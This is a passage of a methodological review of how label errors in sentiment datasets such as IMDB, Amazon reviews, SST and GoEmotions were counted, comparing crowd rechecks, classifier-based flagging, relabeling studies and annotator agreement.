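Confident learning flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews (5.2%) and 533,249 of the 9,996,437 Amazon reviews (5.3%). Northcutt and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check all the flagged IMDB reviews and a random 1,000 of the flagged Amazon reviews.

Five workers judged each item independently. In the general design, which also covered images, each worker saw the item with its given label and the label the classifier predicted, in random order, and could choose either, both or neither. For the reviews, workers judged whether the overall sentiment was positive, negative, neutral or off-topic (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*).

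An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the given label, even if no other label had a majority. By this rule, 725 of the 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews had label errors, which is 2.9% of the test set. Only 173 of these were correctable. The other 552 were no-majority items, though some may be reviews that most workers considered mixed, since the published counts for reviews have no separate category for these.

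Most of the widely quoted 2.9% therefore consists of reviews for which no label got a majority of the workers' votes. Without those reviews, the IMDB error rate is 0.7%, which corresponds to *e* in the accuracy formulas.

In the Amazon sample, 732 of the 1,000 checked reviews counted as errors: 302 were correctable and 430 had no majority. Applying the same proportion to all 533,249 flagged reviews gives about 390,000 errors, or 3.9% of the collection. Excluding reviews with no majority lowers the estimate to 1.6%. The sampling error on the 3.9% is only about 0.15 percentage points in either direction, which is a minor concern as long as the workers' verdicts are sound.

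There was reason to doubt the workers' verdicts on reviews. Northcutt and colleagues set the pay at $7.20 an hour on the assumption that a worker needs five seconds per image, which may be enough time to judge an image but isn't enough to read a film review. They spent $1,623.29 on checking all ten datasets in their audit, most of which contain images.

### The recheck with screened workers

Chong and colleagues wanted to use these verdicts as a baseline for their work on detecting label errors. When they tried the same procedure, they found what they call a significant amount of annotator fraud. Some workers spent unreasonably little time on the text and often disagreed with both experts and other workers.

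They kept the five votes per review and the majority rule but changed how they hired and supervised workers. Workers had to pass a test of four unambiguous questions, live in one of six English-speaking countries, and have at least 500 approved tasks with an approval rate of 99% or more. They mixed questions with known answers into the real tasks, and workers who failed them lost access. They also raised the target pay to $10 an hour. About 70 workers produced the final labels.

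The screened workers spent at least 12 seconds per review on average, compared with at most 5 in the original check. Twelve seconds is only about half the time that Chong and colleagues estimate normal reading would take, so many of the screened workers must have skimmed.

The table compares the two checks of the same flagged reviews. It gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

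| | IMDB, original | IMDB, recheck | Amazon, original | Amazon, recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviews checked | 1,310 | 1,310 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctable errors | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No-majority items | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| All errors | 725 | 541 | 732 | 510 |
| Given label upheld | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |
| Error rate with no-majority items | 2.9% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
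| Error rate without them | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Agreement between workers | 0.131 | 0.464 | 0.014 | 0.556 |

The rates for Amazon again extrapolate from the sample to the whole collection. Chong and colleagues report 505 Amazon errors instead of 510 elsewhere in their paper, with five fewer no-majority items, but this hardly affects the rate.

An agreement of 0.014 means that the original Amazon workers agreed with each other barely more often than people who never read the reviews would have. Under the majority rule, this kind of carelessness is counted as label errors. If five people each picked one of the four answers at random, the given label would get three or more votes only about 10% of the time, so about 90% of the reviews would count as errors even if every label were right.

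Careful reading reduced the number of no-majority items by 35% on IMDB and by 64% on Amazon, but the number of correctable errors rose slightly on both. Many of the split votes in the original check therefore reflected hasty work rather than ambiguous texts. Some of the correctable errors that screened workers confirmed are quite obvious. In one example from Chong and colleagues, a review is labeled "negative", but the reviewer left the cinema a little jittery, thought the film was better than expected and "definitely would recommend" it. Another review is labeled positive and praises the soundtrack, but calls the film a disappointment with a ridiculous result.

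### How many individual verdicts changed

The totals for correctable errors are similar in the two checks, but many reviews changed verdict between them. Each row of the next table covers the reviews that received one verdict in the original check and shows their verdicts in the recheck.

| Original verdict | Recheck: correctable | Recheck: no majority | Recheck: label upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: correctable (173) | 105 | 44 | 24 |
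| IMDB: no majority (552) | 75 | 252 | 225 |
| IMDB: label upheld (585) | 3 | 62 | 520 |
| Amazon: correctable (302) | 142 | 43 | 117 |
| Amazon: no majority (430) | 140 | 79 | 211 |
| Amazon: label upheld (268) | 75 | 31 | 162 |

On IMDB, 433 of the 1,310 verdicts changed, or 33%. The error count fell from 725 to 541 because 249 reviews stopped counting as errors and 65 started to. The two sets of verdicts matched on 877 reviews, compared with about 518 expected by chance given the same totals. The original IMDB check was unreliable but still useful, and it was best at upholding correct labels. The screened workers found a correctable error in only 3 of the 585 reviews whose labels the original workers had upheld.

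The screened workers changed 617 of the 1,000 verdicts on Amazon reviews and agreed with the other 383, compared with about 305 agreements expected by chance. The original verdict on a single Amazon review therefore contains little information. Replacing the labels of the 302 reviews originally judged "correctable" would have changed 117 labels that the screened workers considered right. They would also have replaced 75 of the 268 labels that the original verdicts upheld.

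A disagreement between two groups of crowd workers doesn't show which group was right. Chong and colleagues therefore had experts label 50 reviews from each dataset without seeing the given labels or the workers' answers. The experts agreed on 79% of the reviews, and the other 21% counted as having no majority. The original workers' verdicts matched the experts' on 52 of the 100 reviews, and the new workers' verdicts matched on 72. The improvement was clearer for Amazon, where matches rose from 19 to 31 out of 50, than for IMDB, where they rose from 33 to 41. The IMDB difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

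The screened workers' most common remaining mistake was to uphold a label that the experts did not, which happened on 17 of the 100 reviews. They also wrongly called 7 reviews correctable and 4 no-majority. The experts and workers split between "correctable" and "label upheld" in only 5 cases, so the experts disagreed with each other on at least 12 of the 17. The recheck therefore probably undercounts ambiguous reviews. The original check overcounted them, because 31 of its 100 verdicts were "no majority" when the experts had agreed on an answer.

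The number of correctable errors among the flagged IMDB reviews is fairly certain to be somewhat under 200, although the two checks disagree about which reviews these are. The number of reviews on which workers reached no majority is much less certain, and depends on how carefully they read and how readily they default to the more obvious answer.

### A third count from the same dataset

Klie and colleagues list 499 errors in 24,799 IMDB reviews, a rate of 2.0%. They credit these corrections to the crowd check by Northcutt and colleagues, who reported 725 errors in 25,000 reviews. Klie and colleagues' description of the dataset doesn't explain why both of their counts are lower.

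In the original check, only 173 flagged reviews had a majority for the opposite label. If the 499 errors come from the same votes, at least 326 of them must have had no majority, so Klie and colleagues can't have required three votes for a replacement.

One rule that would fit is to accept the label with the most votes, even if it got only two of the five, and to drop reviews where the vote was tied or the leading answer was neither "positive" nor "negative". Under this rule, 201 of the 725 disputed reviews would leave the dataset, 499 would get a new label, and the other 25 would keep their old one because it led with two votes. This is only a guess that matches the totals, and removing duplicate reviews could also explain some of the missing 201. Klie and colleagues have put their data in a public archive, so comparing it with the original votes should show whether this guess is right.

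The IMDB error rate in these counts ranges from 0.7% to 2.9%, although all of them start from the same 1,310 flagged reviews. The gap between 0.7% and 2.0% is probably due only to how many votes it takes to replace a label.

### Errors that confident learning did not flag

All these totals also leave out any errors among the 23,690 IMDB reviews that confident learning didn't flag. Crowd workers never saw those reviews, whose labels count as correct in the published rates. Northcutt and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound.

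The researchers measured the size of this omission for one dataset, ImageNet. The experts, three of the paper's authors and an experienced data labeler, examined one flagged and one unflagged picture from each of the 1,000 classes, except for 66 classes in which confident learning had flagged nothing. They didn't know which pictures were flagged. At least two of them judged each picture, looking up unfamiliar categories and discussing every disagreement until they reached a verdict. This took 67 seconds per picture on average.

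The experts found label errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Flagged pictures were thus 2.6 times as likely to have an error, so flagging is useful for deciding what to check first. But 89% of the pictures were unflagged, so the errors among them came to about 14% of the whole dataset. Adding these to the 6% found among the flagged pictures raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet to about 20%.

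Most of the increase from 6% to 20% comes from pictures without a single right answer. Among the unflagged pictures, 9.1% showed both the given class and the classifier's alternative, 3.7% showed neither, and 3.2% had correctable errors. If only correctable errors are counted, the estimate for ImageNet roughly doubles, from 2.9% to about 5.7%.

The ImageNet result can't be applied directly to reviews. Many photographs contain several objects, and ImageNet has a thousand classes, some of which overlap. The nearest equivalent in two-class sentiment is the mixed review, and nobody knows how many of the unflagged reviews are mixed. The crowd workers also did better on pictures than on reviews. On the 934 flagged pictures that both groups judged, the crowd workers counted 453 errors and the experts counted 386, a much smaller disagreement than over the Amazon reviews.

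No published audit of IMDB or Amazon seems to include a comparable check of randomly chosen unflagged reviews. Chong and colleagues didn't make one either. They needed the total number of errors to evaluate their detection method, so they assumed that 5% of the labels were wrong, in line with common estimates for other datasets. They write that finding the real number would require a complete re-evaluation, which is generally too expensive.

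Their experiments, however, show that confident learning missed many errors in IMDB. They used *loss ranking*, which sorts items by how low a probability a trained model assigns to their given labels, and averaged the probabilities from three large pre-trained language models. For a fair comparison, they had the screened workers check the 1,310 most suspect reviews, the same number that confident learning had flagged.

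This list contained 909 errors, of which 328 were correctable and 581 had no majority. Confident learning's list had contained 541, so at least 368 of the 909 errors were in reviews that confident learning never flagged, including at least 145 correctable ones. The IMDB error rate is therefore at least 3.6% with no-majority items and at least 1.3% without them. The 1.3% is nearly twice the 0.7% from either check of confident learning's list.

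For Amazon, Chong and colleagues ranked a test sample of 25,000 reviews in the same way and had workers check the 1,000 most suspect. They found 660 errors, 517 of them correctable. That is an error rate of 2.6%, or 2.1% excluding items on which the workers reached no majority. These rates are also minimums, because nobody checked the other 24,000 reviews.

The errors that a classifier misses are probably not a random sample. A classifier that has learned the late-parcel pattern predicts the wrong labels that follow it, so confident learning doesn't flag them. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because a classifier that can't memorize a review's own label can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of other reviews.

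This kind of audit is therefore better at finding errors that lower a model's measured accuracy than errors that raise it. Other classifiers trained on the same labels have probably learned some of the same patterns, so correcting only the flagged reviews could inflate their scores.

Some evidence from images suggests that classifiers and people flag different labels as suspect. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning finds in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and those that people recognize. The same may not be true of reviews, but finding out requires having people read some that no classifier has flagged.

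Having five people read each of 1,000 unflagged IMDB reviews would cost only about $330 in wages, at $10 an hour and about 24 seconds per reading. If 2% of those reviews had label errors, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, or about 200 of the 25,000 test reviews. Five readings of every test review would cost about $8,300.

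## Inspecting the sentences that every classifier gets wrong

In the IMDB and Amazon audits, people checked reviews selected using one classifier. Another approach is to run several classifiers of different kinds on the same test set and have a person read every item for which none of them predicts the given label. Different classifiers tend to have different weaknesses, so an item that all of them get wrong is probably either very hard or mislabeled. Some automatic detection methods also pool the votes of several classifiers, but here a person checks each selected item.

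In the main example for sentiment, Barnes and colleagues were studying what classifiers still got wrong in 2019 and came across label errors along the way. Their study seems to be the only source for the number of label errors in SST. Klie and colleagues also used SST, but they randomly changed some of its labels to create errors they could look for, so their results don't show how many errors the dataset originally had.

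### Four classifiers and six datasets

Two of the four classifiers, BERT and ELMo, had learned general patterns of English from large amounts of unlabeled text before training on sentiment labels. The other two were a BiLSTM, a smaller network that processes a sentence in both directions, and a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. All four are far weaker than current language models. Barnes and colleagues trained each classifier separately on each of six English datasets and tested it on sentences from the same dataset.

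All four classifiers misclassified the same 1,113 of the 7,162 test sentences. The annotator read these and judged that 277 of them, about a quarter, were mislabeled. Barnes and colleagues removed the 277 and published the other 836 as a collection of hard sentences.

Barnes and colleagues don't list the errors by dataset, but they give the number of shared misses in each dataset before and after the errors were removed. The error counts in the table are the differences between those numbers. The size of each test set is approximate and is calculated from the percentages they report.

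| Dataset | Texts | Test sentences | Missed by all four | Label errors | Errors as share of misses | Errors as share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | film reviews | 2,210 | 452 | 91 | 20% | 4.1% |
| SemEval 2013 | tweets | 2,360 | 249 | 98 | 39% | 4.2% |
| Thelwall | microblog posts | 1,270 | 215 | 42 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Täckström | product reviews | 736 | 129 | 34 | 26% | 4.6% |
| MPQA | news | 228 | 39 | 6 | 15% | 2.6% |
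| OpeNER | hotel reviews | 348 | 29 | 6 | 21% | 1.7% |
| All six | | 7,162 | 1,113 | 277 | 25% | 3.9% |

The notes Barnes published with the data confirm the total of 836. The 277 errors can't be checked, because they were removed before the collection was published. Anyone who wanted to recheck them would have to retrain the four classifiers, which might not misclassify the same sentences.

The same subtraction shows that, of the 277 errors, 108 had been labelled "positive", 103 "neutral", 49 "negative", 14 "strong positive" and 3 "strong negative". About a third of the shared misses with a neutral or positive label were label errors, but only 3 of the 106 with a strong negative label were. This is probably partly because Barnes and colleagues didn't count differences of strength alone, so a "strong negative" sentence that was only mildly negative kept its label.

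Some of the errors may come from the conversion of the original annotations rather than from the annotators. Each Thelwall post had separate scores for positive and negative sentiment, which Barnes and colleagues converted into a single label by a fixed rule. A post near a cut-off could easily end up in the wrong class.

Since all four classifiers were marked wrong on these sentences, correcting the labels could only raise their scores. On SST the gain would be at most 4.1 points, a small part of the 47 points separating BERT's five-class accuracy of 53.0% from 100%. The corrections could affect the ranking more. BERT led ELMo by 1.7 points and the bag-of-words classifier by 2.1, and either lead could in principle disappear if the trailing classifier was right on many more of the 91 sentences than BERT.

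The 4.1% figure doesn't apply to SST-2, because SST-2 drops the sentences labeled neutral, along with any errors among them. A neutral sentence mislabeled "positive" stays in SST-2, but it can't be relabeled correctly because the dataset has no neutral label.

### Errors that never reach the reader

The annotator sees a mislabeled sentence only if all four classifiers fail to match its given label. A classifier can match a wrong label by luck or because it has learned the error. BERT failed to match the label of about 1,040 SST sentences, and the annotator read only 452 of them. Any label errors among the other 590 or so went unnoticed, as did any among the 1,170 sentences whose labels BERT matched.

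Adding classifiers hides more label errors from the reader. If each of four classifiers independently reproduces a wrong label one time in ten, all four disagree with the label 66% of the time, and the reader never sees the other 34% of label errors. If each reproduces it one time in five, the reader sees only 41% of the errors. Real classifiers resemble each other, so fewer errors are lost to chance matches than in this calculation, but similar classifiers are also more likely to learn the same errors. The error rates in the table are therefore probably too low, even by this annotator's own standard.

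When classifiers are weak, many of the sentences they all get wrong are correctly labeled but difficult. Label errors make up 39% of the shared misses among the tweets but only 20% in SST, although they make up almost the same share of both test sets. This is because the classifiers jointly missed about 20% of the SST sentences but only 11% of the tweets.

An alternative is to read the mistakes of a single good classifier. In *LlamBERT* (2024), people judged 100 of the IMDB reviews that one model had misclassified, without relying on the given labels, and could answer "mixed/neutral" as well as positive or negative. The paper concludes that the model's answers fit people's judgments better than the given labels did. This method can find label errors that would be missed by reading only the reviews every classifier gets wrong, because a weaker classifier may happen to predict the incorrect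 label.

Barnes and colleagues refer to their annotator in the singular and report no annotator agreement. One annotator's judgments can't show which of the 277 sentences have correctable label errors and which would get no majority label from several annotators. The 277 probably include some of each. The annotator presumably also knew that four classifiers had misclassified every sentence, which may have made it easier to suspect the labels.

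### Mixed opinions and plain facts

The annotator also coded each sentence for features that might explain the misses, and could assign more than one to a sentence. Idioms (132 sentences), negation (97) and sarcasm or irony (58) are real difficulties for a classifier. Apart from wrong labels, the most common features were a lack of sentiment (214) and mixed opinions (185), which are harder to separate from labeling problems.

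Of the mixed sentences, 45% had the label "neutral" and most of the rest had "positive" or "negative". The annotator found the label completely wrong for 34 of the 185 and accepted the other 151. A second reader might well have divided them differently. If all 151 counted as no-majority items, the combined rate for the six datasets would rise from 3.9% to 6.0%.

Emoji cause similar doubts. More than half of the 46 sentences in that category had a cheerful emoji and a negative label, such as a message that Princess Leia would be "gutted", followed by a smiley. Readers could disagree about whether the writer was sad or joking, and the smiley is some evidence for a classifier's answer of "positive".

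Another 144 sentences mentioned something desirable without praising it. The example in the annotation guidelines is "It had a pool." A reader judging what the guest felt might call this neutral, while one judging whether a pool is desirable would call it positive. Such sentences are common in messages between software developers, and researchers have studied them more closely there.

### When a bug report counts as negative

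Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile (2018), in *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research*, used four datasets to test three sentiment classifiers designed for developers' messages. For two of the datasets, trained annotators had first looked for emotions, using a psychological model with six basic ones. The emotions then determined the label, with joy counted as positive, anger as negative, and no emotion as neutral. For the other two, the annotators had simply labeled the sentiment they perceived in each text.

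All three classifiers missed 272 of the 4,014 test texts. One researcher coded the likely cause of each miss, and the team then discussed the results. The category that differed most between the datasets was "polar facts but neutral sentiment". A polar fact is information that most people would find welcome or unwelcome, such as a report that a program has crashed. The category covers texts that state a polar fact without emotion but are labeled positive or negative. One example is "I tried the following and it returns nothing", which an annotator had labeled negative.

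| Dataset | How annotators labeled it | Test texts | Missed by all three | Polar facts as share of misses | Polar facts as share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | emotion model | 1,326 | 88 | 7% | 0.5% |
| Jira (bug and task tracking) | emotion model | 1,759 | 101 | 12% | 0.7% |
| Code Review | own perception | 480 | 33 | 61% | 4% |
| Java Libraries | own perception | 449 | 50 | 89% | 10% |

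The last column is derived from the others. Subjective annotation was a separate category for cases such as annotators choosing "neutral" for a text that expressed an emotion.

Novielli and colleagues conclude that an emotion model makes labels more reliable. The gap is large enough that the instructions probably explain much of it, but the datasets differ in other ways. The researchers who built the Stack Overflow set chose posts partly for their emotional words, which would have excluded many dry bug reports. Two of the paper's three authors had also helped build that set, so they were partly judging their own labels.

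It is also debatable whether these labels are wrong. The Code Review annotators labeled each comment by how they would perceive it if they had received it. A programmer who reads that his code creates an unnecessary list may well be annoyed, in which case "negative" is correct by that standard. The label is an error only if it is meant to record the writer's emotion.

Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?*, found that polar facts in the Jira dataset often had a positive or negative label even though its annotators had used the same emotion model. They suspect this was because the dataset's creators wanted to study how sentiment relates to the time it takes to fix a problem.

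That study trained classifiers on messages from one platform and tested them on another, which made the classifiers less accurate. It then examined 320 texts that both trainable classifiers had missed. About two thirds of the misses were general errors, such as failing to recognize an unfamiliar word or emoticon. Polar facts accounted for only 25 and subjective annotation for 35. With weaker classifiers, label problems made up a much smaller part of the shared misses.

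Whoever categorizes the errors also has some freedom to decide whether to blame the annotator or the classifier. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Sentiment Detection Tools for Software Engineering* (2023) used the same categories for 400 shared misclassifications but renamed "polar facts" to "domain specific". The stated reason is that these texts contain software jargon, such as "bugs" or "resolved", that is inherently positive or negative. The new name suggests that the classifier mishandled the vocabulary, rather than that the annotator mistook a factual statement for sentiment.

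### Repeating the design with language models

No one seems to have repeated the study by Barnes and colleagues on SST with language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest repeats use software data and older models. *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2023) tested three open models, Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM, on 584 texts. All three misclassified the same 46 texts both with and without examples in the prompt. The researchers attributed 16 of these errors to polar facts and 13 to subjective annotation. One of the 13 texts, "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations", was labeled negative. The researchers read it as positive but accepted that both readings make sense.

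Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, compared models that had not trained on the datasets with models that had. The first group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated when they ran it in 2024. Every model in this group missed the same 68 of 1,917 test texts. Alfayez and Binkhonain attributed 41 of these misses to subjective annotation and 15 to polar facts.

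At least one of the five models trained on the datasets matched the given label on 49 of the 68 sentences, and all five missed the other 19. Of these 19, 14 were cases of subjective annotation, so the trained models reproduced about 27 of the 41 disputed labels between them. Some of these matches may be luck, but the models may also have learned the annotators' habits from the training set. Models not trained on a dataset's labels may therefore be better for finding questionable ones.

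A check on another task shows how much the selection rule affects which texts get reread. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reexamined all 46 texts on which GPT-4o, o3-mini or both disagreed with the annotators. A significant portion of these were annotator errors, although most of each model's disagreements were the model's own mistakes. Both models disagreed with the annotators on only 20 of the 46 texts, so a rule that required both to disagree would have left 26 unread.

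A stricter rule requires the models to agree on the same alternative answer. This is automatic when every model misses a two-class label, but on SST's five classes, four classifiers can give four different wrong answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) applied this rule to seven runs of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and two questions met it. The researchers checked one of the two by hand, along with two other suspect questions, and found independent evidence of a wrong label only for the question on which all seven runs had agreed. They warn against treating such agreement as proof, because models can share gaps in their knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

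## Fresh labels and agreement between annotators

Relabeling a random sample can also catch errors that audits miss when annotators check only the examples a classifier selects. The share of original labels that annotators reject in the random sample estimates the error rate for the whole dataset. The margin of error is easy to calculate, but the estimate also depends on who relabels the examples, what they can see and which answers they may give.

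### Reddit comments and 27 emotions

For the GoEmotions dataset, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had three raters read each of 58,009 Reddit comments and choose one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". If no two raters shared a choice, two more read the comment. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

In 2022 Surge AI, a company that sells data labeling, had its own workers judge whether the emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate. They found what the company calls strong errors in 308 comments, or 30.8%. The 95% sampling interval is about 28% to 34%, so sample size isn't the main source of doubt.

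The company stood to benefit from a high count because it used the result to advertise its workforce. Its post doesn't report how many workers judged each comment or how often they agreed, so the 308 could be any mix of correctable errors and comments with no majority label.

Some of Surge AI's examples are convincing, such as "hell yeah my brother" with the label "annoyance". Others are doubtful. The post objects to the label "sadness" for "[NAME] wept" because the writer was using the idiom "Jesus wept". The original raters saw the name, but the published dataset hides it, and most people who read the published text would probably choose sadness too. Surge AI also complains that the raters didn't know which forum a comment came from. One comment about a man's "traps", meaning his trapezius muscles, makes sense only to someone who knows it comes from a bodybuilding forum. If Surge AI's workers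 had this kind of context, their error count includes labels that a careful reader of the text alone could not have got right.

The number of classes matters even more. A comment labeled "annoyance" that expresses anger has the wrong emotion but the right sentiment. Most of the published examples do have the wrong sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), but the company presumably picked striking ones, and it doesn't say how many of the 308 errors are of this kind. If any of them have the right sentiment, the rate of wrong sentiment labels must be lower than 31%. Results from Demszky and colleagues' own classifier suggest that confusion between related emotions is common. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed items and false alarms, was 0.46 on the full set of emotions and 0.69 when they grouped the emotions by sentiment.

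Two teams of annotators can also apply different standards for when a text expresses an emotion. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model on several emotion datasets, with a separate output for each, and ran it on 2,765 social-media texts. The output trained on GoEmotions detected fear in 7.6% of the texts, and the one trained on BRIGHTER detected it in 70.8%, yet the two ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order. Öhman and Koufakou attribute much of the gap to how common the label "fear" is in each training set. New annotators could likewise reject many GoEmotions labels only because they apply a stricter or looser standard than the original annotators.

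### Tweets relabeled with the help of other posts

Xiao and colleagues relabeled 120 tweets from SemEval 2016, each originally labeled for its sentiment towards a given topic. They found that 28 of the original labels (23.3%) were wrong. For a random sample this size, the 95% interval would be about 16% to 31%, but their definition of an error and their choice of tweets both probably raised the measured error rate.

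The researchers think a label should record the attitude of the person who wrote the post, so they looked for two more posts by that person on the same topic, usually from within two years. Three of the paper's authors then labeled the person's attitude based on all three posts. If most of the posts were positive, the label was positive. If one post was clear and the other two were unclear or irrelevant, the clear post determined the label. If all three were unclear, the label was "neutral".

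Suppose a loyal Arsenal supporter tweets in fury after a defeat but praises the club in the other two posts. Under this rule the correct label is "positive" and the original label "negative" is an error, although almost anyone who read the tweet would call it negative. The rule also fits poorly with Xiao and colleagues' own principle that the label should reflect the attitude at the time of posting.

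The neutral option also raises the count. The dataset's creators had discarded neutral tweets and kept only the positive and negative classes, so whenever Xiao and colleagues judged a person's attitude neutral, the given label was wrong and the original scheme had no correct label to replace it.

They chose two tweets that were still online for each of 60 topics, one positive and one negative where possible. This gives the rarer label more weight than it has in the full set of 4,346 tweets, and rare labels tend to contain a larger share of errors. For example, if 80% of the tweets were labeled positive, with 10% of those labels wrong, and 20% were labeled negative, with 36% wrong, the error rate of the full set would be about 15%. A sample with equal numbers of each label would have an error rate of 23%.

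The three relabelers agreed fairly well before they compared notes, and they discussed every disagreement until they reached a verdict, so the 23.3% figure doesn't count ambiguous tweets separately. The sample from a hate-speech dataset in the same paper was more skewed, because they reread only posts on which the original annotators had disagreed. The 48.7% error rate they found in those 76 posts is weak evidence about the rest of that dataset.

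### Readers who guess the stars

Reviews allow a stricter test, because readers can guess the rating from the text without seeing the given label. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) tried a version of this on themselves, reading pairs of film reviews by the same critic with the ratings removed and judging whether one was more positive or the two were equal. They measured rating differences in notches of half a star, or 10 points on a 100-point scale.

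| Difference in rating | Pairs | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 notches or more | 50 | 100% |
| 2 notches | 41 | 83% |
| 1 notch | 67 | 69% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

Guessing would have been right a third of the time. IMDB's cut-offs put the mildest negative and mildest positive reviews three points apart on a ten-point scale, which corresponds to three notches. This supports leaving out the middle scores, although 50 correct judgments are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

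Readers of a real dataset have a harder task because they must compare reviewers who use different scales. Pang and Lee cite a note on Rotten Tomatoes that two stars out of five from one lenient critic can be positive. They also quote a critic who says his reviews sometimes suggest a higher or lower grade than he gave, because the text may leave out his overall impression of the film.

A much larger test used short reviews of mobile apps. For *Fault in your stars*, Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues (2017) had three people read 8,600 random reviews of ten popular Android apps and guess the number of stars. The study used the majority guess, or the average if all three differed. The readers agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.7, but their combined guess matched the exact rating for only 61% of the reviews. The next table groups both the ratings and the guesses into three classes.

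| Actual rating | Reviews | Text read as 1–2 stars | Text read as 3 stars | Text read as 4–5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 stars | 2,535 | 92.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 3 stars | 1,015 | 48.8% | 39.1% | 12.1% |
| 4–5 stars | 5,050 | 8.2% | 10.0% | 81.8% |

The text and the rating fell into different classes for 20% of the reviews. More than a third of these conflicts involve three-star reviews, which two-class datasets such as the Amazon and Yelp sets leave out. Among the 7,585 reviews with other ratings, readers assigned the opposite class to 6.4% and a middling rating to another 8.4%.

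The 6.4% is the closest figure here to a rate of correctable errors, and it is about five times the 1.3% minimum for IMDB. Part of the difference comes from the design, since people read every app review in the sample. App ratings can also become outdated. In a survey by Aralikatte and colleagues, 65% of the users said they never change their rating when they update the text of a review. Someone who gave an app five stars may later write that the new version keeps crashing but leave the rating unchanged. This could explain why negative text with a high rating was far more common than the reverse.

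The readers' instructions probably added some conflicts. Readers were to give five stars only to text with no complaint or request, and three stars to text that mixed praise and criticism. They therefore gave three stars to a five-star review whose writer loved Instagram but couldn't post a video. These rules would mostly move reviews into the middle class, so they explain the 8.4% better than the 6.4%.

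Other studies cover more reviews by using a classifier to label the text. In *Fault of Our Stars*, Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026) report that text and stars conflict in 18.6% of 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. However, their classifier matched hand-made labels on only 83% of 300 test reviews. Such a classifier would conflict with about 17% of the ratings even if every rating fitted its text, so its mistakes could account for nearly all of the 18.6%. More than half of the conflicts involved a three-star rating, and only about 2% of all reviews combined a clearly positive text with a low rating or a clearly negative text with a high one.

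In *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews*, Fazzolari, Cozza and colleagues (2017) left out three-star ratings. Their classifier classified about 12% of the one- and two-star hotel reviews on TripAdvisor as positive and about 5% of the four- and five-star ones as negative. It was trained on 4,000 strongly worded reviews and had no neutral option, so it labeled every mixed review either positive or negative. Most of the conflicting reviews had two or four stars, and those they examined mixed praise with criticism. The 12% and 5% are therefore a better guide to how many reviews are mixed than to how many ratings are plainly wrong.

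### Tweets labeled twice

Another way to judge labels is to have several people label the same items and count how often they agree. This can be done while a dataset is still being built, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Researchers often treat the rate of agreement as a limit on how well a classifier can score.

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, trained classifiers on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that annotators had labeled negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by two annotators or by the same annotator on two occasions. The study scored both annotators and classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It counts a disagreement between positive and negative four times as heavily as one that involves neutral.

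The table covers the eight language datasets with more than one annotator, as well as a separate set of English tweets about stocks. The last two columns give the raw share of matching labels.

| Dataset | Same annotator twice, alpha | Two annotators, alpha | Classifier, alpha | Two annotators, matches | Classifier, matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.739 | 0.613 | 0.516 | 67.5% | 63.9% |
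| Polish | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.528 | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| Slovenian | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.443 | 59.7% | 53.8% |
| Bulgarian | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.375 | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| German | 0.666 | 0.344 | 0.425 | 49.7% | 61.0% |
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.763 | 0.329 | 0.465 | 49.7% | 55.9% |
| Albanian | 0.447 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| Spanish | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.110 | 45.1% | 53.1% |
| Stock tweets | 0.815 | 0.438 | 0.475 | 74.9% | 76.0% |

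Annotators who labeled the same tweet twice often chose a different label the second time, in 22% of cases for English. Low self-agreement is a clear warning of careless work. One person labeled more than 95% of the 275,588 Spanish tweets with a self-agreement alpha of only 0.244, and Mozetič and colleagues call the Spanish annotation largely a waste of effort. High self-agreement is less informative, because an annotator who misreads a slang word the same way every time will still be consistent.

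Two annotators of English tweets gave different labels 32.5% of the time, but one chose positive and the other negative only 3.4% of the time. Nearly all the other disagreements were over whether a tweet was neutral, just as most conflicts between text and stars involve the middle of the scale. A two-class dataset that leaves out neutral texts should therefore have much higher agreement.

### Whether agreement limits a classifier's score

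Mozetič and colleagues' main hypothesis is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In an earlier paper on the stock tweets, *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015), Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues made the same claim about agreement between financial experts.

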